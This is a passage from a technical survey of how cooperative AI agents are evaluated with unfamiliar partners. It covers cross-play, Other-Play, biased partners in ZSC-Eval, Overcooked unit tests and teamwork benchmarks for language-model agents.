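The second method has almost no gap because its agents are mediocre with every partner. State blocking has a large gap, but its cross-play score is twice as high.

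Researchers can also pair agents trained with separate implementations of the same method, or with different methods. *State Blocking* reports pairings across different methods separately, as "held-out" cross-play. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) similarly tests agents with other seeds of their own method and then, separately, with populations of 24 agents from two other methods, including some that are only partly trained.

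### The lever game

Researchers designed cross-play between seeds of one method to study how strangers can coordinate without agreeing on a plan first, which makes it a less strange substitute for a person than it may seem. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) explain the problem with a small game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. They get 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise, so the best they can do is guess, for an average of 0.1. If one lever is worth only 0.9, guessing among the other nine averages 1/9, or about 0.11, but two players who both choose the odd lever get 0.9 every time.

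Self-play doesn't find this solution. Two players who train together can settle on any of the 1-point levers and earn the full point, but players from another run will probably have settled on a different one. Hu and colleagues' algorithm, Other-Play, prevents this by shuffling the labels during training. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,[\,J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\,],$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. A rule like "pull the third lever" stops working, because the partner's third lever may be any of the nine. The 0.9 lever is the only one that every relabelling leaves in place. In Hanabi, the relabelling swaps the colours of the cards.

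Hu and colleagues had in mind several companies whose self-driving cars will meet on the road. The companies can't agree on every manoeuvre in advance, but they could all adopt the same learning algorithm, and cross-play measures how well that would work. Cross-play is a narrower test than cooperation with any new partner, because the partner is another agent built with the same algorithm for the same purpose. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) draw an analogy to people in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, where they describe independent training as a proxy for the independent decisions that people make when they have to coordinate.

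The analogy is weakest where people use information that the algorithm ignores. If the levers stand in a row, two people might both pull the leftmost one and get the full point. An Other-Play agent would pull the 0.9 lever, so a person who pulled the leftmost one would get nothing. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) improved cross-play by making agents compatible with a wider range of equally good strategies. But in the ideal case they describe, agents prepare for every partner their algorithm could produce and no others, so an algorithm could meet that standard without preparing its agents for people.

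### From Hanabi bots to Hanabi players

Hu and colleagues did try their agents with people. First they trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using three seeds for each of four network designs, and ran cross-play among the agents of each method:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task (predicting whether a card is playable) | 24.09 | 17.65 |
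| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods score nearly the same in self-play but very differently in cross-play. The researchers then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with the best Other-Play agent, from the last row, and one with a leading self-play bot from earlier work. That bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed, so it had not obviously failed that test. With people, it averaged 9.15 points, compared with 15.75 for the Other-Play agent.

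The agent with the higher cross-play score also did better with people, but the scores did not carry over well. The self-play bot scored less than half as much with people as in cross-play. Hu and colleagues also let teams keep their points after losing all three lives, which happened in 85 per cent of games with the self-play bot and 45 per cent with the other. Under the usual rule, where such games score 0, the two bots could have averaged at most 3.75 and 13.75. The participants were not experts, so part of the drop may reflect weaker play. *State Blocking* likewise reports generally lower scores with people than between agents in Overcooked, and attributes this to participants' varying experience.

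Hu and colleagues claim only that good cross-play is necessary for success with people. They argue that agents that can't work with agents from another run of the same method are unlikely to work with a person. This is a reasonable judgement about a method, but a second lever game shows that it doesn't hold for every agent.

### Perfect agreement on the wrong rule

Treutlein and colleagues' game has two levers and two rounds. The players gain 1 point in each round if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other chose. They can only guess in the first round, which is worth 0 on average. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice, or by both switching to the other lever. If they didn't match, they guess again. Two players who repeat therefore earn

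$$0+\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0)=0.5$$

on average, and so do two players who switch. When one repeats and the other switches, they always fail after a first-round match and average −0.5.

Other-Play rates both strategies as equally good, and in Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, training runs learned each about equally often. The researchers then added a tie-breaking rule so that separate runs would settle on the same strategy. A neural network with fixed random weights assigns each candidate strategy a number, and every developer keeps the strategy with the highest number. With this rule, cross-play scores rose almost to the theoretical maximum. The problem was meant to exclude arbitrary rules like this one, so Treutlein and colleagues took the result as evidence that the field had defined the problem badly.

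The same game can show how agents with perfect cross-play fail with people. Suppose the tie-breaking rule happens to select switching, and that people always repeat a choice that has just worked. Method A uses the rule. Method B doesn't, so half its runs repeat and half switch. The averages over many runs are:

| | Self-play | Cross-play | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A: every agent switches | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
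| Method B: half repeat, half switch | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing in both rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Method A has no gap and the highest possible cross-play score, yet its agents do worse with people than they would by guessing. Training more seeds wouldn't reveal the problem, since every new agent would also switch. Method B scores poorly in cross-play, but half of its agents would earn 0.5 with people, so a low cross-play score doesn't rule out a particular agent.

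Agents may learn the same rule without anyone programming it in. When Hu and colleagues trained Other-Play on Hanabi with their simplest networks, the agents cooperated almost perfectly with one another. With more complicated networks, the agents developed different strategies and their cross-play scores fell. Some of the agreement among the simple agents may therefore have come from their common design, which a person doesn't share.

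Language models learned from human writing and could have picked up human conventions, which might make them safer stand-ins for people than other trained agents. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a game where one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and the other, Bob, has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If they haven't agreed on what the light means, the best choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees a net score of 5 points.

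Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean cat, which worked when it played with itself. In a game with GPT-5.2, it made the same choice while describing it as arbitrary. GPT-5.2 took "light on" to mean dog and described this as the natural convention. If most people would use the same convention, at least one of the models wasn't following it. More capable models didn't reliably do better. For example, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

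Hayler and colleagues improved the results by giving every agent the same written principles for coordination, after which the agents consistently removed the wall for a safe 5 points. That strategy should work with a person too, since anyone can then see the animal. If the shared text had instead contained the sentence "light on means cat", cross-play would have risen to 10 points, but a person who hadn't read the text would have had to guess. In this game, a private code therefore earns a higher cross-play score than the strategy that works with strangers.

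### Different code, same method

Agents might share fewer of these habits if several teams each wrote their own version of an algorithm, but that is expensive, so researchers usually vary only the seed. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* examines whether this shortcut matters. The researchers trained Other-Play agents for Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They made 22 implementations by changing details such as the number of network layers, the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds. They discarded 11 implementations whose agents played poorly even in self-play.

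Among the other 11, the mean cross-play score was 4.89 within an implementation (95 per cent interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 across implementations (4.75 to 4.94). Given these intervals, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point, but there is no sign of a large one. For this method in this game, pairing agents from different seeds seems to approximate pairing agents from different implementations fairly well.

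The experiment involved no people, so it can't show that either kind of cross-play predicts results with them. A single team also made all the versions, and separate teams might have interpreted the algorithm in ways this team didn't think of. Even independent teams would reproduce a rule that belongs to the algorithm itself, so if the published method included the tie-breaking network, every faithful implementation of Method A would switch levers.

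### Partners that favour one contestant

Pairing agents trained by different methods gives each agent more varied partners, and it would reveal Method A's weakness as soon as it was paired with an agent that repeats. But Wang and colleagues warned that the comparison can be unfair if the test partners resemble those that one of the agents trained with.

Simmons and colleagues measured this in their spacecraft-landing game, where one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They trained agents with different pools of partners and tested them with new partners from the same procedure and from three others:

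| Agent trained with | New partners, same procedure | Partners from other procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents saved at three skill levels | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| A population of agents that train with one another | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Partners with human-like delays and limited perception | 203.4 | 266.6 |

If each team reported results with its own kind of partner, the first agent would appear to beat the third by 77 points. When Simmons and colleagues compared these two agents using only partners whose procedures were unfamiliar to both, they found no detectable difference, with the third 4 points ahead (95 per cent interval −1.8 to 10.0).

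Familiarity is only part of the reason for the 77 points. The partners with human-like delays were the hardest for every agent, so the third agent faced the most difficult test when its partners came from its own procedure. A fair comparison therefore needs to use the same partners for every agent and exclude those from any procedure that one of the agents trained with. This gets harder as researchers compare more methods, because each method rules out another source of partners.

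The delayed partners also varied much more than those in the other pools. Each agent's scores had a standard deviation of more than 100 points across the 15 delayed partners, compared with 7 to 29 in the other pools, so partners from the usual training procedures were nearly interchangeable in this game. If people vary even half as much as the delayed partners, an average over the usual pools would hide most of the difference between an agent's best and worst human partners.

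## Whether partners with built-in preferences cover how people behave

Partners in ordinary cross-play differ in habits and skill, but they all learned to maximise the team's score, whereas people may also have other aims. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built an Overcooked kitchen called Distant Tomato to show how this can cause failures. A soup of three onions and a soup of three tomatoes both earn 20 points, but tomatoes take so much more walking that the best plan is to cook only onions. Every partner in an ordinary self-play pool settled on that plan, so an agent trained with the pool learned nothing else. If a person prefers tomatoes and puts two in the pot, the agent adds an onion, and the mixed soup earns nothing.

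### Hidden rewards and scripted partners

Yu and colleagues' remedy, hidden-utility self-play, trains two players together on different rewards. One earns the ordinary game reward. The other earns a hidden reward that its teammate can't see:

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\phi(s,a_1,a_2)\cdot w.$$

Here $s$ is the state of the kitchen and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the players' actions. The vector $\phi$ records which events have just happened, such as picking up a tomato or putting an onion in a pot, and $w$ sets the points for each event. The researchers drew the weights in $w$ at random from short lists, such as −10, 0 and 10 for putting an onion in a pot. They gave the soup reward a weight of 0 or 1, so some partners got no reward for the team's score. They trained 36 biased partners, selected 18 whose event counts differed widely from one another, and added 18 partners trained only for the team's score.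 The final agent practised with random members of this pool. It has a memory of the current game, so it can learn to infer what its partner prefers.

For testing, the researchers wrote a separate set of partners by hand. One carries onions to the pots and does nothing else, and it wanders to a random free tile when the pots are full. Another does the same with tomatoes. There are also partners that keep putting onions or dishes on the counters, and some that spend half their time loading pots and half trying to deliver soup. These are some of the average scores, with the range for three methods whose training pools contained no biased partners:

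| Kitchen | Scripted partner | Three other methods | Hidden-utility self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Loads onions only | 324–335 | 377 |
| Distant Tomato | Loads tomatoes only | 16–23 | 278 |
| Distant Tomato | Loads tomatoes and delivers | 165–180 | 235 |
| Many Orders (three pots, three recipes) | Loads tomatoes and delivers | 296–329 | 325 |

Researchers still use such scripts. *PopGen* (2026) tests Overcooked agents with hand-designed partners, including one that only fetches onions and loads the pot.

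Yu and colleagues also tested the four kinds of agent with 60 volunteers, 12 in each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents, then played 24 games in which they tried to score as high as possible. In the scored games in Distant Tomato, the agent trained with biased partners lost the large advantage it had in the scripted test. It averaged 332 and 306 points in the two starting positions, while the others averaged between 314 and 351.

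The script had still exposed a real fault. The other agents put a wrong ingredient into a partly filled tomato pot about 0.4 times a game, compared with 0.21 for the agent trained with biased partners. That agent also correctly added a tomato to such a pot 1.41 times a game, which the others never did, and participants generally agreed that it was the best partner in this kitchen. Yu and colleagues point out that people who want a high score may adapt to the agent. A scripted partner never gives up on tomatoes, so a test that uses one can reveal the fault but greatly overstate how much it lowers the score.

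Testing with scripts could also miss an advantage. In Many Orders, the agent trained with biased partners showed no benefit with the partner that loads tomatoes and delivers, but with people it scored 59 points more than the next best agent. It collected far more soups from the middle pot, which the other agents tended to ignore.

### How ZSC-Eval builds and chooses partners

ZSC-Eval, the toolkit from Wang and colleagues, uses hidden preferences to generate partners for testing instead of training. A partner's reward is

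$$r_w(s,a)=r(s,a)+\phi(s,a)\cdot w,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary game reward and $a$ stands for both players' actions. No weight may exceed 20 in size, and at most three may differ from zero. Wang and colleagues limit the number of events to rule out very strange behaviour.

Suppose both players receive 20 points for each soup, whoever delivers it. The partner also earns 3 points for each ingredient it puts in a pot and loses 20 for each soup it delivers itself. If the partner loads 12 onions and the tested agent delivers the four soups, the partner earns $4\times20+12\times3=116$ while the team scores 80. If the partner delivered all four soups itself, it would earn only 36. It therefore learns to carry onions and leave the serving to its teammate, much like the scripted partner, but nobody has to program its movements.

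Each partner trains with a teammate that earns only the ordinary reward, so the teammate learns an approximate best response, the policy that earns the highest team score with that partner. Wang and colleagues generated up to 194 candidate partners this way and discarded any that couldn't complete a delivery even with their best response.

Joint training, like self-play, can teach partners arbitrary conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, an onion-carrying partner and its teammate may both have learned to walk clockwise. A tested agent that walks anticlockwise would then lose points even if it left the onions to its partner and served every soup. This is a fair test of working with a stranger, but one can't tell from a low score whether the preference or the convention caused it.

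Many of the candidates are similar, so the toolkit selects a smaller set. It compares their best responses because two quite different partners may require the same thing of an agent. For example, a partner that avoids plates and one that avoids the serving area both need someone else to serve, so using both would largely test the same skill twice.

For each best response $i$, the toolkit counts events during play and stores the counts as a vector $\theta_i$. It then builds a matrix with entries $K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$ and looks for the subset of partners with the largest determinant. With two partners and two kinds of event, the determinant is the square of the area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span, so it is large when the vectors are long and point in different directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best responses to three partners load and serve as follows:

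| Best response to | Onions loaded | Soups served |
|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Partner 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Partner 3 | 1 | 4 |

For partners 1 and 2, the determinant is $(9\times2-1\times8)^2=100$. It is 1,225 for partners 1 and 3, and 900 for partners 2 and 3, so the toolkit would choose 1 and 3. With many candidates, there are too many subsets to check, so the toolkit samples subsets at random, favouring those with large determinants, and keeps the best one it finds.

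It then adds weaker versions of the chosen partners, saved earlier in training, when the partner and its best response scored about half as much. The final set contains 20 or 30 partners, depending on the kitchen, and each tested agent plays 50 games with each partner.

### Scoring against the best response

An average score would favour agents that do well with the most productive partners. ZSC-Eval instead divides the tested agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response:

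$$\frac{J(\pi,\pi_w)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_w),\pi_w)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the tested agent, $\pi_w$ the partner and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi_w)$ its best response. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | With partner A | With partner B | Mean score | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 200 | 40 | 120 | 1 |
| Agent 1 | 150 | 36 | 93 | 0.825 |
| Agent 2 | 180 | 8 | 94 | 0.55 |

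Partner B contributes so little that the best response to it earns only 40 points. Agent 2 earns a fifth of that with B but still has a slightly higher mean score. The ratio shows Agent 2's failure with B, so it is the better measure for a service that has to work for every customer. If only total output matters, the mean score is better, because losing 4 points with B lowers the ratio as much as losing 20 with A.

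The ratio is accurate only if the best response in the denominator, which is itself a trained agent, achieves the maximum possible score. If the true maximum with B were 50, Agent 1's ratio with that partner would be 0.72 instead of 0.9.

Wang and colleagues combine the ratios with an interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. This makes the result less sensitive to outliers, but it can hide the failures that biased partners are supposed to reveal. For example, an agent with ratios of 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.85, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 with eight partners would have an ordinary mean of 0.65 but an interquartile mean of 0.825, even though it is nearly useless with two of them. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting the range of the middle half, which leaves out the same two partners. A suite meant to find failures should also report the worst results.

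### Expert partners and later uses of the toolkit

Wang and colleagues split the test partners at their median self-play score and found that agents trained with current methods did worse with the stronger half, which they call experts. Training with a larger pool of partners also helped less with experts. They suspect that the training pools contain too few experts with different styles.

The finding concerns ratios, so agents didn't necessarily score fewer points with experts. An agent that earns 90 of a possible 100 points with a moderate partner and 150 of a possible 250 with an expert scores more with the expert, but its ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Also, the onion carrier described above would earn little or nothing with a copy of itself, since neither would serve the soup, so it would count as moderate however well it carried onions. The experts may therefore be mostly partners that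 can do every job, which makes it harder for the tested agent to work out which jobs to leave to them.

If the same weakness appears with skilled people, a study with beginners could miss it. More than 90 per cent of Yu and colleagues' volunteers had never played Overcooked, whereas 70 of the 145 participants in Wang and colleagues' study had played the commercial game. But skilled people may also be better at working around a clumsy agent, and a trained expert partner does not necessarily share that ability.

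Later work has adopted biased partners for both training and testing. *CooT* trains an agent on records of biased partners playing with their best responses, then uses the determinant method to select test partners from the same initial pool. The agent hasn't met the test partners, but their preferences are defined by the same kinds of event as those of the training partners. This gives it an advantage over agents trained with other partners, similar to the familiarity effect in the spacecraft-landing game.

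ZSC-Eval's results may have a milder form of this bias. Hidden-utility self-play ranked first in 48 per cent of the benchmark's Overcooked comparisons, and Wang and colleagues note that the method builds its training partners in much the same way as the benchmark builds its test partners. This similarity probably doesn't fully explain the result, because in two kitchens, evaluation with the test partners ranked five methods much as human evaluation did.

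Tests with these partners also don't always distinguish the better agents from one another. In a football scenario with three attackers, Wang and colleagues gave partners preferences about passing, catching and shooting. Self-play had a ratio of 0.20, while the other six methods ranged from 0.66 to 0.81, with many overlapping confidence intervals among those six. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, the leading agent scored well above the next best with 12 held-out biased partners in one layout, 249 points against 166, but only slightly above it in another, 25 against 24.

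*OvercookedV2* (2025) argues more broadly that the original Overcooked doesn't pose a meaningful challenge for zero-shot coordination, and that this casts doubt on methods tested only there. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that even self-play did well in two of the standard kitchens, and added kitchens with more recipes and more need to share resources. A kitchen in which almost any competent agent succeeds is a weak test, even with better partners.

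### Who writes the list of events

Yu and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to settle the question of coverage. For any fixed way of playing, there is a hidden reward under which a partner would play that way. Their proof first gives the teammate its best response to the chosen behaviour and then treats the teammate as part of the environment. It then sets the reward for every action in every state so that the actions the partner takes more often are worth more, according to

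$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a^*)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a^*\mid s)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the long-run value of an action, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is how often the partner takes it in state $s$, $a^*$ is the partner's most frequent action there, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the partner's objective rewards randomness. If the partner goes left four times as often as right, going left must be worth $\alpha\log4$ more.

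The theorem allows a different reward in every state of the kitchen, but the partners in actual tests have preferences about only a short list of events. In ZSC-Eval's published list for Overcooked, six events can carry a bonus or penalty: picking up an onion, a dish or a soup, putting an ingredient in a pot, delivering, and standing still. Each partner can have preferences about at most three of these, which allows 274 combinations, including no preference at all (twice as many if the two possible weights on the soup reward count separately). These combinations are few compared with the ways people could play.

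The toolkit counts movements and the use of counters but always gives them zero weight, so no partner earns a bonus for walking clockwise or keeping a particular counter clear. Some of these habits may still develop indirectly. For example, a partner that earns 10 points for every onion it picks up could learn to drop onions on the counters so that it can fetch more.

Preferences about routes are harder to capture. In Yu and colleagues' study, participants reported that the most annoying problem in the ring-shaped kitchen was players blocking each other. Suppose the toolkit happened to generate one partner that moves clockwise and an otherwise identical one that moves anticlockwise. Their best responses would pick up, load and serve the same numbers of items, so the determinant for a set containing both would be zero. The selection would then discard one of them, although an agent needs to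 cope with both directions.

### What a fixed preference leaves out

Yu and colleagues limit their theorem to people who are "non-adaptive and consistent", but real people forget, hesitate, learn and change their minds. A designer can sometimes give a partner a preference that makes it act the way such a person does, but the partner may stop acting like that person when the tested agent does something new.

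A person who forgets to bring plates and a simulated partner that loses points for picking them up might look the same in recordings, because both load the pot and leave the finished soup in it. If the tested agent leaves a plate beside them, the person will probably use it, but the simulated partner still has a reason to avoid it. An agent that learned to help by handing over plates would therefore do well with the person and badly in the test. The best response to the simulated partner is to do all the serving, which the person might resent.

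Hesitation raises a similar problem. ZSC-Eval can give a partner a bonus of 0.1 for standing still, and the partner will do so when it loses the least reward by waiting. People are more likely to hesitate when they are confused, perhaps because the agent has just blocked them or taken the onion they were reaching for. People are also slower in general. Yu and colleagues inserted seven idle steps before each of the agent's steps in their human study because people in earlier trials had disliked playing with a much faster agent. Simmons and colleagues' delayed partners represent such limits directly, but they still vary less than real players.

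A partner whose preferences change during a game is easier to build, since a researcher can switch its weights halfway through. *CooT* reports that its agent remains stable when its partner suddenly changes. But a scheduled switch happens regardless of what the agent does, whereas a person may stop cooking tomatoes because the agent has just ruined a tomato soup. To reproduce that, the designer would have to make the switch depend on the agent's behaviour, and would need to know what makes people give up and how quickly. Reproducing how people learn over several games would also require a partner that retains what it learned from one game to the next.

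### Fitting the rewards to the people

Wang and colleagues say designers can address the problem of coverage by fitting the partners' rewards to the intended use. They start from the "reward hypothesis", the idea that any goal can be described as maximising the expected sum of some reward. They mention care robots and team sports as applications with different kinds of partner. The designer of a care robot, for example, might learn that many users insist on pouring their own tea, and could then build a partner that gets a bonus for pouring its own. Designers can include common preferences as well as rare ones that would be especially troublesome.

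Partners with built-in preferences work well for representing stable preferences that the designer knows about. They work less well for mistakes, because the reward hypothesis is about goals, and a person who forgets a plate usually has the same goal as one who remembers it.

To estimate how an agent will perform after release, the designer also has to know how common each preference is among people. ZSC-Eval selects partners for variety, which helps find faults, but a rare style of play can then count as much as a common one.

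The missing information could come from several sources. Wang and colleagues suggest using language models to design rewards, which could add events that a designer overlooked but wouldn't show how many people care about them. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) describes Overcooked agents with adjustable weights for delivering soup, loading onions and plating, labelled "Discourage", "Neutral" and "Encourage" in its human experiments. Researchers could ask future users to describe their own habits on the same scale, though people might not play as they say they do.

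Yu and colleagues propose estimating the distribution of rewards from records of human play. This would tie biased partners more closely to real behaviour but give up one of their main advantages, that they need no human data. The estimates would depend on whom the researchers recorded and which agents those people played with, as human proxies do.

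## Whether hand-written unit tests catch the failures that matter

Knott and colleagues wrote unit tests for Overcooked to catch rare failures that full games and studies with people can miss. The tests show fairly precisely what an agent does in a chosen situation, but it is much less clear whether agents that pass more of them cause fewer problems for people.

### From a situation to a test

Knott and colleagues sort their tests into three categories, according to what the agent has to take into account.

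State tests put the agent in an unusual kitchen where the right action is the same whoever the partner is. In one test, the partner already holds a plate, and the agent should fetch an onion for the left pot because it is best placed to do so.

In partner tests, the right action depends on what the partner is like, but the agent can act correctly without remembering anything. For example, if a stubborn partner is carrying soup to the serving area and the agent is in the way, the agent should move.

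Memory tests require the agent to work out from earlier moments what kind of partner it has. In one, the partner has left the keyboard, and the agent should pick up the soup and deliver it. This takes memory because, at any single moment, a player who has left looks the same as one who is about to move.

The researchers start each test from a general description, such as "the partner has temporarily stopped playing". They then place the players and objects so that the right behaviour would be obvious to a person with time to think, and add a success criterion and a time limit. For example, if both players hold the same kind of object and the partner is closer to using it, the agent passes by putting its object on a counter. The suite has ten kinds of test: five for states, three for partners and two for memory.

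Conventional software usually needs only one or two tests per situation. A trained neural network may act differently if a plate is one counter further along, so Knott and colleagues made several versions of each test with slightly different starting positions. They scored each test by the share of successes in 50 trials. If an agent passes 65 per cent of those trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval still extends about 13 points either way.

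The researchers developed the method on Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, then designed four new ones in case the method suited only the originals. In one of these, Bottleneck, the cooks often have to use a corridor that fits only one of them at a time.

### What the scores added to the average reward

All the tested agents were trained by reinforcement learning with human models as partners. Some of these models were behaviour-cloned, and others were planners, which list the jobs to be done and choose one. The planners had adjustable settings for human traits such as pausing. None of the trained agents scored above 65 per cent on the tests.

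For comparison with the unit tests, Knott and colleagues measured each agent's average reward with 20 held-out human models, ten cloned and ten planners. The two measures often disagreed. Starting training games from moments in human play generally raised the test scores but not the average reward. The reward fell only for agents trained with planners, and in one kitchen those agents also did worse on the partner tests.

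Training with a mixture of ten cloned models and ten planners, instead of 20 cloned models, raised the average reward but left the test scores about the same. Knott and colleagues think the reward most likely rose because the held-out partners were the same kind of mixture. The entire gain came from Bottleneck, so it wasn't a general improvement.

Disagreement alone can't show that the tests matter to people, since tests of something irrelevant would also disagree with the reward.

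### A planner without a memory

As a check on the tests, Knott and colleagues ran them on a planner with its settings at their most capable. They expected it to do well on state and partner tests but not on memory tests, because it chooses each action from the current state of the kitchen. Its one use of the past is to make random moves after being stuck for some time, which they didn't expect to help much. They also tested planners fitted to records of human play, and the best cloned model for each kitchen:

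| Player | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable planner | 86% | 95% | 75% |
| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% |
| Behaviour-cloned model | 21% | 45% | 29% |

The capable planner also beat the trained agents on memory tests, although it had almost no memory and their networks had one. A high score on these tests therefore isn't evidence of memory, though Knott and colleagues may be right to conclude that the tests capture reasonable behaviour in a wide variety of situations.

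The success criterion probably explains the anomaly. In both kinds of memory test, the partner either stands still or moves at random, and the agent passes by taking over its jobs. A planner that always does the most urgent job can deliver the waiting soup without working out that its partner has left. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) discusses a principle from the study of animals that fits this case: behaviour should not be credited to a higher faculty if a lower one can explain it.

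A better memory test would come in pairs. Suppose the kitchen looks identical in two tests. In one, the partner hasn't moved for 30 timesteps, so the agent should deliver the soup. In the other, the partner has been working steadily and is about to deliver it, so the agent should fetch an onion. An agent without memory sees the same scene both times and must choose to deliver with the same probability $q$. If only this first choice counts, its average score is

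$$\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12,$$

whatever $q$ is, whereas an agent that remembers can score 1. With the idle partner alone, an agent that always delivers also scores 1. Such an agent could be irritating to work with, because people often stop for a moment to think and don't want someone to take over their job each time.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) directly compares Overcooked agents with and without memory, trained with partners that were fast at some jobs and slow at others. The agent could tell its partner which job to do. Agents with memory performed better, and their partners spent more time on the jobs they were good at. The researchers could predict a partner's speed from the agent's memory, and the predictions improved as the game went on. The predictions were much less accurate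 for agents that had trained without any influence over the partner's job.

An agent may therefore fail a memory test because remembering its partner was never useful during training. It might also remember its partner but fail because the test kitchen is unfamiliar.

### What the validation leaves open

The planner's high scores support the other tests less than they appear to. The same team gave the planner a list of sensible jobs, such as putting an onion in the pot and delivering the soup, and wrote tests that reward doing the sensible job. The scores show that the planner and the tests are based on a similar idea of good play, which people may not share.

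The cloned models averaged 71.8 points with the held-out human models, not far below the fitted planners' 77.7, but scored far lower on the tests. Perhaps the tests put them in situations that the recordings didn't contain. Real players, who are slow and distracted, might also fail many of the tests. The planners fitted to human play paused on about 60 per cent of timesteps, so a task of ten moves would take them 25 timesteps on average, and a player that slow could run out of time even while making the right moves.

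Knott and colleagues do not report how people score on the test suite. Having people take the tests would be a simple way to check the claim that the right behaviour is obvious. If most players did something else in a given test, the researchers would need to change either its success criterion or its time limit.

### Situations with more than one right move

Knott and colleagues left out only a few situations for being ambiguous, but that doesn't show that ambiguity is rare in ordinary play, because they were looking for clear cases from the start. Their conference poster describes the first step of the method as identifying situations "in which desired agent behavior is clear".

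A small change makes the onion test ambiguous. If the partner's hands are empty, the agent could reasonably fetch either an onion or a plate, depending on how the partner likes to play. The choice of direction around the ring-shaped kitchen is ambiguous in the same way. Much of cooperation consists of settling questions like these, and an agent that does every job well can still be bad at working out who should do which job.

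Knott and colleagues suggest that a test could accept any of several reasonable behaviours. In the onion example, an agent that always fetches the plate would pass such a test. If its partner chose between the two jobs at random, both would go for the plate half the time, but the agent would still score 100 per cent.

A more useful test would have the partner commit to one job and check whether the agent switches to the other. The right answer would then be clear again, and an agent that always fetches the plate would fail half the time. But a scripted partner that never switches jobs removes part of the difficulty. Two people who reach for the same plate may both step back, then both reach for it again. To test for that, researchers need a partner that also reacts, and a game long enough to show whether the pair manages to divide the jobs.

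### Suites for language-model agents

Later suites also used constructed situations and added some of the missing controls. In *LLM-Coordination*, inspired by the work of Knott and colleagues, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) chose 66 situations from Overcooked, Hanabi and two chase games, again filtering out ambiguous ones. They wrote three multiple-choice questions about each situation, covering the state of the game, the partner's intentions and the best next action. The strongest model, GPT-4-turbo, correctly answered more than 80 per cent of the questions about the state of the game but fewer than 40 per cent of those about the next action.

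The same model did surprisingly well in full games of Overcooked, outscoring agents trained by self-play in three of the five kitchens when it played with a copy of itself. A wrong move in Overcooked often wastes only a few timesteps, and the questions were about deliberately difficult moments. In Hanabi, where a wrong card loses a life, the model averaged 13 points, compared with about 24 for trained agents. Agashe and colleagues found that some question scores correlated with game scores, but they had only four models. With so few, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

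These models are now old, but *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu et al., 2026) tested 18 current ones on 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork. In each task, a scripted teammate causes a problem, for instance by pressing for an unsafe shortcut or withdrawing from the discussion in distress. The teammate's lines are fixed, but which one comes next depends on how language-model judges label the agent's last message. A program then checks the outcome.

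Each agent also does the task alone with all the information, and again in a team where the scripted teammate behaves well. Wu and colleagues count only the tasks that the agent can solve alone. This makes it less likely that a low score reflects a lack of general ability, a possibility that the original Overcooked tests left open. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest overall score, 76.6 per cent at its default setting and 82.2 with more reasoning. Here are some of the default results:

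| Aspect of teamwork | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Repairing work taken over from a weaker model | 98 | 84 | 64 |
| Keeping the team on track | 67 | 94 | 84 |
| Handling conflict | 30 | 16 | 8 |
| Average of all eight aspects | 76.6 | 76.5 | 71.0 |

The two leading models have almost the same average score but different weaknesses, which is useful to know before deploying either. In the conflict tasks, the agent scores 1 for reaching the best deal for the team, 0.5 for standing firm without reaching it, and 0 for giving in. This is one way to grade behaviour when pass/fail is too crude, but it requires a known value for each possible deal.

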